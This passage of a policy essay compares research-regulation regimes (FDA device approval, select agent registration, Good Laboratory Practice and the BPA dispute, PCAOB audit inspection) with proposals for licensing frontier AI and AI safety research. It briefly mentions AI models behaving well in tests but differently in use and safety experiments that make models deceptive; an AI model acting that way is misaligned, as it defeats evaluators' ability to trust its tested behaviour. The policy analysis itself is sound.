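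Longer review can discourage research by using up patent life. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European rules, describes an economic model of this effect. In the model, three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort aimed at the European market by about 13%, though the figure depends on the model's assumptions.

Rogers attributes the fall in injuries largely to makers' greater exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s the makers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance. They lost that defence when the devices moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for some devices whose makers already lacked the defence, and Rogers found no improvement in safety. An AI approval law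 that protected developers from lawsuits could therefore remove one of their reasons to look for failures.

The safety results are less certain than the patent results. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, points out in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, written about an earlier draft, that the FDA's database of injuries and deaths added new kinds of report during the 1990s, including manufacturers' reports in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I came at about that time, so a comparison of injuries before and after may partly reflect the change in reporting. In the 2025 version, Rogers also checked injuries per medical procedure for some of the devices, and serious injuries as a share of all reports, and his conclusions held. But his estimates have changed between versions. In a draft of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) estimated the increase in new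 firms after a move to Class I at 200%, compared with 72% in the 2025 version.

Fiedler also doubts that the results for moves from Class III apply to the rest of that class, because the FDA moved devices with an unusual risk profile. Rogers agrees that his estimates apply to the less risky types within each class.

More patents don't necessarily mean more exploration. The FDA reclassified only established types of device, and Rogers wrote in 2023 that he was measuring improvements to existing devices rather than radical innovation. Much of the new work may have been what Benner and Tushman would call exploitation, though some of the growth after devices moved to Class II was in new coatings and less invasive ways of placing a device in the body. His results are good evidence that approval slows the improvement of known products, especially by newcomers, but they don't show how many new kinds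 of product it prevents.

They also give little support for regulating frontier AI lightly. Rogers estimated that moving a device type to a lower class was likely to make it less safe until the type was about 30 years old for moves from Class III, or 63 for moves from Class II. Large language models are far younger than 30 years.

### How approval can create trust and evidence

Patients, and often their doctors, can't easily tell a good implant from a bad one. Suppose half of all new implants work. A cautious patient may refuse them all, so even the maker of a good implant loses sales. If a regulator screens implants so that nine out of ten approved ones work, more patients will accept one, and the good maker may gain more in sales than it spent on trials. Carpenter and colleagues have argued along these lines that approval can increase demand and encourage firms to enter a market.

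Rogers found more entry when approval became easier, which seems to contradict this. But doctors had years of experience with the devices in his study, so they needed the FDA's judgement less. Trust should matter most for new kinds of product, and neither of his samples includes any. Rogers calls premarket review a compelling approach to high-risk, groundbreaking products.

The argument that approval requirements encourage experiments depends on the regulator's power to refuse a product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would collect before selling a product, so the firm tests more. A firm with other products in development also has reason to behave well, because it will need the regulator's approval again.

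Firms' conduct after approval offers some evidence for this. Drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 came with 85 commitments to further studies. Five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite, firms had fulfilled only 26 of them. Some of the others may have needed more time, but a company that already has permission to sell a drug has less reason to hurry.

Most of the tests that a regulator requires are established ones, so they would count as exploitation. But the need for evidence can also lead to new methods. Carpenter and Ezell describe how experience at the FDA contributed to the use of surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the result people care about. For example, a cancer trial can measure whether a tumour grows instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Researchers still argue about how far to trust such measurements. Cancer researchers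 outside the agency also played an important part in developing the phased trials that the FDA came to expect. That work depended on their freedom to try methods the regulator had not yet accepted.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

Carpenter and Ezell examine what the FDA relies on to approve drugs and devices, and whether a frontier AI regulator could rely on the same things. They take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicine. The table summarises their comparison.

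| What approval needs | Drugs and high-risk devices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A particular molecule or device | Hard to define, because models are general and people can modify them |
| Known firms | Patents and costly trials make firms easy to identify | Largely met for the original developers, less so for firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, large samples and established statistics | Largely unmet, because some harms are unknown and tests can mislead |
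| Testing that outsiders can see | Registered studies, with outside scientists involved | Weak, because developers' records and disclosures are incomplete |
| Sales and development that are hard to hide | Insurers and doctors favour recognised products | Partly met, because large training runs need large data centres |

An AI product is hard to define for practical as well as legal reasons. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of hip implant patients because they received the same device. An AI developer may release several versions of a model, and its customers may train them further or connect them to other software. A regulator that learned of a failure in one version would have to work out which others shared it.

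These changes after release also make it unclear who should apply for approval. A device maker needs the FDA's permission before altering an approved Class III device in a way that affects safety, according to a Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies report on FDA data. The maker knows the device and can test the change, but a company that adapts someone else's AI model may lack both the expertise and the information to do so. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the regulator may not know the company exists.

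The risk from an AI model can also begin before release. A drug that fails in trials usually stays on the shelf, where it does little harm, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval before a large training run, before some later modifications or even before operating a large data centre. This may be the most important question in their paper for exploratory safety research, because any of these requirements could mean getting approval before an experiment instead of after it.

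Testing is the condition furthest from being met. Toxicologists know that many drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how to estimate its probability. AI evaluators can't assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms they worry about, and they may not have thought of others. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests regulators apply to banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well in a test but differently in use.

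Carpenter and Ezell see some conditions that favour approval. Training a frontier model is expensive, which may keep the number of developers small enough for a regulator to supervise, and the companies that supply the computing power may be able to detect large training runs. Cheaper methods or laboratories abroad could weaken both advantages. California's disclosure law, which took effect after their paper was written, has made the largest developers somewhat easier to observe, but it has created nothing like the supervision of American banks, which in 2022 involved more than 60,000 government examiners.

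Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA's powers grew slowly. A 1906 law let the government act against most drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and drug makers did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962, by which time the science of clinical trials had advanced. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them. They acknowledge the main objection, that the worst AI risks might leave no opportunity to learn from a mistake.

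This slow approach is harder to copy in AI because the field changes so fast. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the FDA's staged process as a way to involve regulators throughout development, so that fewer new risks appear after approval. They also warn that American agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Several generations of frontier models would come out during a three-year trial, the median length in Rising and Moscovitch's sample.

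### An investigational exemption for safety experiments

Whether AI safety researchers would need an equivalent of the investigational exemption depends on what the law controls. A rule that covers only release, like the MONITOR Act's, would leave laboratory experiments as unrestricted as bench tests of an implant. If developers needed approval for training or internal use, a safety team might need permission for every model it built, and an exemption would matter a great deal.

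The device rules are a reasonable starting point because they distinguish studies by risk. A university committee could approve work on small models kept inside a laboratory, while the regulator reviewed experiments that made a frontier model deceptive or connected one to the internet. A single approval could also cover a whole study. The FDA lets sponsors make limited changes to a device during a study in response to what they learn, if they notify the agency within five working days. Under a similar rule, Sheshadri and colleagues could have built all 56 of their AuditBench models and revised their auditing tools under one approval.

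Other parts of the arrangement would need to change for AI. An exemption would have to depend more on containment than on consent, because an escaped or stolen model might harm people who, unlike patients in a device trial, haven't agreed to take a risk. Device sponsors also state in advance what they will measure. Researchers looking for unknown failures can't say what they expect to find, but they could more easily specify the limits of an experiment, such as the size of the model and what it can connect to.

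Developers might try to exempt ordinary product development by calling a training run safety research. The FDA bans the marketing of investigational devices, and a similar rule could partly address this problem by keeping any model trained under the exemption out of products until it receives full approval. A developer could still learn how to build a more capable model and use that knowledge elsewhere, so the regulator would need to inspect some of the work.

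Stern's findings suggest that the wording of an exemption could matter less than clear guidance on how to apply for it. Without such guidance, the first team to propose a new kind of experiment would have to learn by trial and error what the regulator wanted. Rogers's results suggest that this would be hardest on teams with little regulatory experience, which would include many university groups. An exemption also would not give these teams access to a developer's unpublished models.

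An AI research exemption would need a separate rule for publishing models. The device exemption permits supervised studies but not general distribution, and researchers who put a deceptive model online for others to examine are distributing it. The European Union's research exemptions may have a similar gap. If the AI exemption did not cover publication, researchers could still run the experiment, but others could not easily check it on the same model. A law could avoid this by letting researchers publish flawed models below a certain capability level and share more powerful ones only with approved laboratories.

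## Registration of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens

American microbiologists need the government's permission to possess plague bacteria, whereas a device maker can test an implant on a laboratory bench without asking the FDA. The rules for microbiologists cover "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm if stolen or released. Much of the research on these agents aims at vaccines, treatments and early detection, so the rules restrict protective work. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared this research before and after Congress tightened the rules. Scientists published more papers afterwards, but each paper cost several times as much.

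### How the select agent rules work

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that no law prohibited this, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty only to wire fraud, for using a false letterhead. Stephen Morse, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), helped design the first controls. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received a listed organism. After somebody mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had neither sent nor received samples since 1997 did not have to register.

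The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups from possessing select agents, including users of illegal drugs and people convicted of crimes that carry more than a year in prison. It also set a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly holding a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register if they possess, use or transfer select agents. This registration works as a licence, because officials can refuse, suspend or revoke it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also provides for fines.

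The regulations in the Federal Register (2002) added requirements for written safety, security and emergency plans, training, and record-keeping. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the regulations would affect more than 1,500 institutions, cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year, and ban some types of experiment.

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture keep the list of select agents and must review it every two years. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (2024) amended and republished its part of the list in December 2024. The list had 42 entries in 1997 and 65 by 2015, including Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. For human diseases, officials consider how harmful and contagious an organism is and whether vaccines or treatments exist.

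Everyone who will have access to the pathogens sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which checks for anything that would bar them. An approval lasts three years, and anyone still waiting for one needs a registered colleague beside them at all times. Laboratories also keep an inventory of their vials, virus stocks and infected samples. Inspectors compare it with what is in storage, typically once a year, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012). The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* lists 196 inspections in 2024.

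In the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, Congress asked for safeguards "commensurate with the risk" of each agent, but for years the regulations applied the same controls to everything on the list. Since 2012 they have set extra requirements for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, of which there were originally 13. Laboratories must keep these agents behind three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, and must continually assess whether each person with access is still suitable.

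### More papers at a higher price

Dias and colleagues studied two regulated organisms, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia but isn't on the list. They counted papers and authors, traced which organisations published together, and compared the number of papers with the research funding awarded. They left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles.

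Papers per year rose markedly, more new authors entered the field, and more organisations took part and worked together. Contrary to expectations, no small group of gatekeeper institutions came to dominate. But authors also came and went faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

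Joint papers by American and foreign researchers increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax. The decrease was in studies that did not involve live, virulent anthrax bacteria. The rules restricted these studies least, so the rules may not be the main reason for the decrease. Most of the scientists the group interviewed thought collaboration had increased since 2002, but they also found it slower and more tedious because of restrictions on sending samples and admitting people to laboratories.

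The largest change was in cost. The table gives Morse's figures for papers per million dollars of funding and the cost per paper those figures imply.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
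| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If costs for those two would otherwise have risen at the same rate as the control's, the extra increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. However, Graber reported in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the control's figure stayed the same, in which case no adjustment is needed.

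In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, blamed much of the cost on compliance. Some researchers told her that paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going to security cameras, guards and walls. They had to record precise volumes even when moving virus or bacteria between containers in the same laboratory.

### How the funding surge complicates both results

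A rule can make research more expensive without reducing how much gets done, if the budget grows fast enough. Suppose a field produces 17 papers a year on a budget of $1 million. Its output then falls to 3 papers per million dollars, so the old budget would fund only 3 papers a year. If the budget rises to $10 million, the field produces 30 papers, nearly twice as many as before, although each costs more than five times as much.

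Biodefence funding had a surge of this kind. In *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, Anthony Fauci, then director of the infectious disease institute at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), put biodefence spending in 2000 and 2001 at between $50 million and $75 million. The president's budget for 2003 would raise it to $1.7 billion. Without this money, the higher cost could have reduced the number of papers, so the surge may well have hidden a loss.

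The surge may also have caused some of the higher cost. A field that receives more than twenty times as much money has to train people and equip laboratories, and they may not publish anything for years. A budget note from Fauci's institute in *Ebright QAs* includes $371 million for biodefence buildings and facilities in 2003. Dias and colleagues took their totals from databases of research funding, which may have left out buildings, but new teams would have been slow to publish anyway. *Klebsiella* research presumably had no comparable surge, so using it as a control can't remove this effect. A better control would be an unlisted pathogen that received a similar amount of new money.

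Morse adds other possible causes. The study did not consider whether the type of research had changed, or that laboratory animals and studying them under high containment were becoming more expensive. Universities were also charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. The rules almost certainly made research more expensive, since guards and paperwork cost money, but probably by less than the fivefold increase for anthrax suggests.

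The increase in anthrax research could also have reduced research on other subjects. Miller reported in The Scientist that more than 750 microbiologists had signed an open letter complaining that biodefence spending had forced deep cuts in NIH grants for basic research. The director of the institute that awards many of those grants called the figures misleading.

Paper counts don't show how much of the work was exploratory, either. According to Shurtleff and colleagues, laboratories at the highest level of containment prioritize tests of vaccines and treatments for FDA approval. These tests often compete with basic research for the same rooms and staff. A laboratory could therefore do more research overall but less exploratory research, for reasons that have little to do with the select agent rules.

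### Researchers and laboratories that left

Growth across a field can hide losses at individual laboratories. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their collections of microbes rather than register them. Morse responds that the programme's staff worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and that it isn't clear how many had already been lost for lack of money. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agent research.

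For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety officers and companies about changes to the rules in 2012 and 2017. Many researchers closed their programmes on the SARS coronavirus when the government listed it as a select agent in 2012, seven years before a related virus caused Covid-19. One researcher, who knew the paperwork from working with another select agent, changed subject mainly to avoid it. Others used weakened or related strains for some experiments, and those results may not apply to the dangerous strain. Berger and colleagues interviewed a limited number of people and present their findings as illustrations, so they can't show how common these decisions were.

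Several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but still hired people to study tuberculosis. The bacterium that causes it also needs a high-containment laboratory, but it isn't on the select agent list. This suggests that the rules deterred the universities more than the general cost of handling dangerous organisms did. Across the programme, 27 institutions gave up their registration in 2015 and 16 in 2016, leaving 276. Some wanted less administration, while others had changed subject or moved the work elsewhere.

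Unclear standards caused delay, as Stern found with new medical devices. From 2017 laboratories had to prove that their methods for killing a select agent worked before they could treat a sample as harmless. Official guidance encouraged them to make the remaining risk "as low as realistically possible" but set no specific standard. University safety committees, unsure what inspectors would accept, either imposed their own very strict standards or hesitated to approve anything. Nearly a year later several virus laboratories still had no approved method, so researchers could not take their samples out of containment for further experiments. The tests cost from about $100,000 to several million dollars, paid from research budgets.

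Outside research, some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents, partly because they feared fines for paperwork mistakes. This could delay the discovery of an outbreak.

Later publication counts are hard to interpret. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* (2022) reports that the number of papers on anthrax vaccines peaked in 2006 and had been declining since 2013. The decline began soon after the Tier 1 requirements, but alarm about the anthrax letters had also faded by then, and the analysis includes many countries where American rules don't apply.

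### What the rules may have prevented

The rules responded to real dangers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at an army laboratory for 30 years, sent the anthrax letters. At Texas A&M University, a researcher without approval to work with select agents caught brucellosis from a contaminated chamber in an approved laboratory. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its laboratories had sent out possibly live anthrax samples. A criminal records check would probably not have stopped someone like Ivins, which is why the 2012 rules added continuing assessments of people with access to Tier 1 agents.

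Laboratories reported 639 releases, 88 losses and no thefts between 2004 and 2010, according to research that Morse cites. Only one loss proved real, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the sample. No thefts in seven years is a good record, but it is weak evidence that the rules prevented any. Even if the rules had no effect and thefts occurred once every twenty years on average, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none in seven years. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that no incident in 2024 posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture, but this is equally hard to attribute to the rules.

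Registration also can't control every source of these pathogens. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that every select agent except smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus can be found in nature, in hospital laboratories, or in sick people and animals. Casadevall and Relman agreed that the rules improve security most for organisms that are hard to obtain elsewhere. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) notes that the programme covers synthetic DNA only when it forms a whole genome, which leaves out shorter dangerous sequences.

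In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of the affected investigators still agreed that the government should regulate select agents, though many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers. Preventing one epidemic could be worth far more than the papers lost, but nobody can count the attacks that regulation may have prevented.

### Comparison with research on dangerous AI abilities

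In both fields, researchers may need to work with the hazard they want to protect people from. A team that wants to know whether an AI model can break into computer systems has to let it try, and in 2026 some safety tests harmed outsiders. If a legislature licensed such research directly, the select agent programme would be one of the closest precedents.

An annual inventory can reveal that a vial is missing, although it could miss a thief who takes a few cells and grows more. It would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged. An AI regime would therefore have to rely more on controlling and recording access to the computers that hold the model. Software can do much of this automatically, which might make it cheaper than measuring droplets by hand, but protecting a valuable model from skilled thieves would still be expensive.

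A list of dangerous organisms is also easier to write than a list of dangerous models. The anthrax bacterium has a name and known effects, but AI models are hard to define and can change after release, so reviewing the list every two years would probably be too slow. If the law used a computing power threshold instead, some researchers would choose models just below it, much as pathogen researchers turned to weakened strains. In both cases, the results might not apply to the more dangerous version.

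Funding may be the most important difference. Biodefence researchers received a large increase in public money at about the time their costs rose, and AI safety researchers can't count on a similar increase. A team whose fixed budget covers 17 studies could afford only 3 if its costs rose as much as they did for anthrax research. With the smaller increase for Ebola, after allowing for the control, it could afford about 11. People whom Berger and colleagues interviewed recommended separate funding for compliance, and a government that licensed AI safety research could provide this from the start.

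## Accredited testing laboratories and inspected financial auditors

AI evaluators are more like people who check other companies' products or accounts than like the scientists covered by the select agent rules, who handle a hazard themselves. Laboratories that test chemicals for American regulators must follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for running and recording studies. Accountants who audit companies listed on American stock exchanges must register with a regulator that inspects their work. Both regimes began after scandals and made evaluators easier to check, but critics say they also favour old methods over better new ones.

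### How fraud led to Good Laboratory Practice

A company that wants approval for a pesticide pays for safety tests, often at a commercial laboratory, and sends the results to the government. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) explains that other scientists rarely review or repeat these tests, and that this made fraud easier. In the 1970s, a federal investigation into sloppy work at private laboratories led to a criminal case against one of the largest, Industrial Bio-Test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the affair cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. Three men from the laboratory went to prison in 1983 for doctoring data.

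The FDA issued the first Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in 1978, and the EPA followed in 1983. A laboratory must write a plan before the study begins, document its staff's training, calibrate its instruments, check the purity of the chemical being tested and keep all the raw data. It must also record any departure from the plan, such as a technician giving some rats the wrong dose. An outsider should be able to reconstruct the whole study from these records. Quality assurance staff who are independent of the study check the work, and government inspectors visit the laboratory.

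Under GLP, as under ISO 9000, outsiders check that people follow written procedures. Separate documents called test guidelines usually specify what a laboratory measures, and they cover details such as the number of animals and the organs to examine. Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies*, notes that laboratories may add measurements to those in a guideline. GLP therefore allows new methods, but a laboratory that does only what the guideline requires will not use them.

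Regulators give GLP studies more weight mainly because they can check them. Becker, Janus and colleagues, who wrote from five trade associations, point out in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2009) that an agency can obtain the raw data from a GLP study and recalculate the results. Journal reviewers normally see only a summary. An official who doubts a university's result may be unable to find out whether someone made a mistake in the laboratory.

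### Could the standard tests detect harm from bisphenol A?

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. It acts like weak oestrogen, a sex hormone. Many university researchers have reported that very low doses harm the prostate, mammary glands or brain in laboratory animals. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) nevertheless declared normal exposure safe, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*, the agencies did not use nearly 1,000 other studies because they did not meet the GLP criterion.

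Myers and colleagues, some of whom had done research that the agencies set aside, objected that GLP ensures good records but not good science. A laboratory can comply with it while using a poor design, unskilled technicians or outdated measurements. Their main example was a mouse study, funded by the chemical industry, that Rochelle Tyl directed at the research institute RTI International.

Tyl's team had given some of the mice natural oestrogen as a positive control, a substance that should produce an effect if the test works. Myers and colleagues argued that the mice responded only to doses of about 100 to 200 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. BPA is typically about 1,000 times weaker than natural oestrogen when it acts through the classical oestrogen receptors. Mice that need 100 micrograms of oestrogen might therefore need about 100 milligrams of BPA, far more than people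 consume. If this is right, the study could not have detected harm at the doses in dispute, even with careful record-keeping.

The choice of measurement could matter as much as the choice of animal. Myers and colleagues describe an experiment on prostate tissue from mice exposed to low doses before birth. A conventional stain showed no effect, but antibodies that mark particular cells showed abnormal growth. Tyl's study relied on organ weights, conventional microscopy and developmental milestones, all methods that Myers and colleagues say were established by the 1950s.

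Tyl replied that her team had chosen the control dose because it produced the fullest range of effects. An earlier study in the same strain had found heavier uteruses in young mice at a tenth of that concentration. The animals had also eaten the hormone with their food, which makes it less potent than an injection. Most studies that found harm from BPA had bypassed the digestive system. When an animal or person swallows BPA, the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of it before it reaches the general circulation.

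Tyl also doubted whether the university findings were reliable. An influential study from Frederick vom Saal's laboratory had reported enlarged prostates in male mice after low doses of BPA, using groups of six or seven. Two larger studies could not reproduce this. Myers and colleagues rejected those studies because their positive controls had shown no effect. Tyl replied that vom Saal himself had recommended the control dose. Her own study used 28 mice of each sex per group in each generation. Small groups make chance results more likely, and journals that prefer positive findings may publish the chance results and leave out the rest.

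Large groups don't solve the problem Myers and colleagues raised, though. Testing more mice makes the laboratory's results more precise, but it can't reveal abnormal cells that the laboratory's stain doesn't show.

Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, complained that Tyl's paper gave the age of the mice as about 14 weeks, although she had told one hearing that they were six months old and another that they were five months old. Age mattered because the prostate grows as a mouse gets older, and the critics thought the untreated mice had suspiciously large prostates. Tyl later gave the range as 16 to 19 weeks, based on when the mothers had mated and given birth. Records of the kind GLP requires helped to settle the mice's age, though GLP had not prevented the confusion.

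The two sides disagreed less about GLP than their language suggests. Becker and colleagues accepted that it should not be the only criterion for using a study, and Myers and colleagues did not want to abolish it for industry. They disagreed about whether studies that comply with GLP should get more weight.

Tyl reports that virtually all the newer measurements in test guidelines came from exploratory research. Before regulators adopt a procedure, scientists publish a proposal, several laboratories try it on known and disguised chemicals, and experts review the results. This protects regulators from unreliable methods, but it can take a long time. In 1996 Congress ordered the EPA to develop better tests for chemicals that disrupt hormones, with a deadline of 2000. The agency did not announce a set of procedures to examine until 2009, and Myers and colleagues considered them inadequate.

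### CLARITY-BPA tried both approaches on related rats

American health agencies tried to settle the dispute with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA, which started in 2012. An FDA laboratory ran a standard GLP study, known as the core study, and university scientists used their own methods on siblings of the rats in that study. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) reports that a panel judged the scientific merit of the proposed university projects, and FDA scientists advised only on whether the laboratory had the space and staff to support them.

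The FDA laboratory bred all the rats and housed them in the same conditions. Some groups received BPA by mouth at one of five doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Others received a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control, or no active substance. Dosing began before birth and either stopped at weaning or continued. The core study examined the rats after one and two years. The universities examined tissues from as early as the first day of life, without knowing each animal's dose. Differences in feed, housing or strain therefore could not easily explain why the two kinds of study disagreed.

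The core study and several university teams still disagreed. The core study concluded that BPA posed no plausible hazard at the lower doses, while the university teams reported effects even at the lowest. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights* (2021) collects the published findings. The table compares the findings for three organs, using that collection and a summary by the NIEHS (2021), the environmental health institute that funded the programme.

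| Organ | Core study | University studies |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | No changes in tissue | Changes in structure and gene activity, but no effect on anxiety |
| Mammary gland | More cancer at the lowest dose, which the authors did not attribute to BPA | Altered development, with larger effects at lower doses |
| Prostate | No cancerous lesions | None from BPA alone, but more cancer if the rats later received oestrogen |

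The university results were more mixed than either side tends to suggest. One team found little or no effect on the testes or sperm. Another compared 1,160 immune measurements in BPA-treated and untreated rats and found 45 significant differences. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 58 if BPA had no effect and the measurements were independent. That team concluded that BPA was unlikely to impair the immune system.

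The mammary gland result shows why researchers who shared rats still disagreed. Toxicologists usually expect a larger dose of a harmful chemical to cause more harm, so the core study treated an increase in cancer at only the lowest dose as probably unrelated to BPA. Many hormone researchers expect some effects to weaken or reverse as the dose rises, and they took the same increase as support for their own results. Barry Delclos, one of the core study's scientists, told Environmental Health News that his team doubted the low-dose effects partly because they did not increase with the dose.

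The consortium had planned to end with a combined interpretation, but its members could not agree on one. John Bucher, who had helped start the programme, thought the results suggested that standard studies may miss some hazards. *Data integration analysis and interpretation*, which combines eight of the university studies, goes further, arguing that low-dose effects must be biologically relevant because different laboratories found them in several organs of the same animals. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* takes the opposite view, noting that synthetic oestrogen produced clear effects in the core study, so the rats were sensitive enough, but BPA showed no consistent effect at low doses.

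Later work has not settled the matter. In 2023 EFSA set a daily limit for bisphenol A of 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. According to *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, it based the limit on an increase in one type of immune cell in mice, which CLARITY-BPA had not measured. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* objects that scientists don't know what this increase means for health, and reports that official limits proposed since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000. Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), who work for a consultancy and a plastics manufacturer, re-examined the core study in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* and judged that even its highest dose had no adverse effect.

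The BPA case is fairly good evidence that standard tests can omit measurements that might reveal a hazard. It gives little reason to think GLP reduced exploratory research, since university researchers kept publishing on BPA with government grants while regulators set most of their papers aside. The rules mainly affected which studies regulators used and which ones commercial laboratories had reason to run. Similar rules could have more effect on AI safety researchers without their own grants, because their income might depend on tests that a regulator accepts.

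A joint programme would be easier to run in AI because a developer could give identical copies of a model to a standard evaluator and an exploratory team, whereas CLARITY-BPA had to breed and dose rats for years. The teams should still agree beforehand on what would count as a dangerous finding, since having identical copies wouldn't settle how to interpret the results.

### How inspectors check company auditors

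Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, although the company pays for the audit. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Only firms registered with the board may audit companies listed in the United States. This registration works as a licence, like that of pathogen laboratories, because the board can refuse or revoke it.

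The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the files to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. If the evidence was insufficient, the inspectors report a deficiency. The firm has reason to fix it because the board publishes inspection reports and can punish serious violations.

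The PCAOB announced that its 2024 inspections found the overall deficiency rate at the largest firms had fallen significantly. That is encouraging, but the board was assessing the results of its own work. Auditors may have become better at finding errors, or only better at documenting what they did. A stronger test would compare how often companies with inspected and uninspected auditors later had to correct their audited accounts.

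### Did inspection slow the use of data analytics?

Auditors traditionally check a sample of a company's transactions. If a company has a million invoices, 50 of them fake, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 0.3% chance of picking at least one fake. Data analytics software can examine all million invoices, and might find the fakes if, for example, they came from suppliers who shared a bank account with an employee.

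Auditing standards changed more slowly than audit software. An older article in *Compliance Week* reports a complaint that the standards reflected what auditors could do 50 years earlier. An auditor who could examine every transaction would still have had to take samples. A regulator told the magazine that standards should not force auditors to do things that were no longer relevant. Gensler (2024), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, noted in *Statement on Technology-Assisted Data Analysis in Auditing* that nobody had updated the relevant standards since 2010.

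Inspection could add to the delay, because a method that finds more fraud also creates more evidence against the auditor who uses it. The software in the example might flag 2,000 invoices, nearly all of them legitimate. If the auditor had time to investigate only 200 and one of the others proved fraudulent, the file would contain a warning that the auditor had not followed up. An auditor who had checked a sample of 60 and missed the same invoice would have no such warning on file.

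The American Accounting Association's *Can Regulation Keep Up with Rapid Changes in Audit Technology?* describes a study of inspection reports from 2019 to 2024, which found that auditors repeatedly failed to test automated controls and data produced by a company's own systems. This gives auditors a further reason for caution about data analytics, which often depends on such data, because those who use more of it have more testing to show an inspector. The inspectors may be right to insist on this testing, since an analysis of every invoice is of little use if the company's system has left some out.

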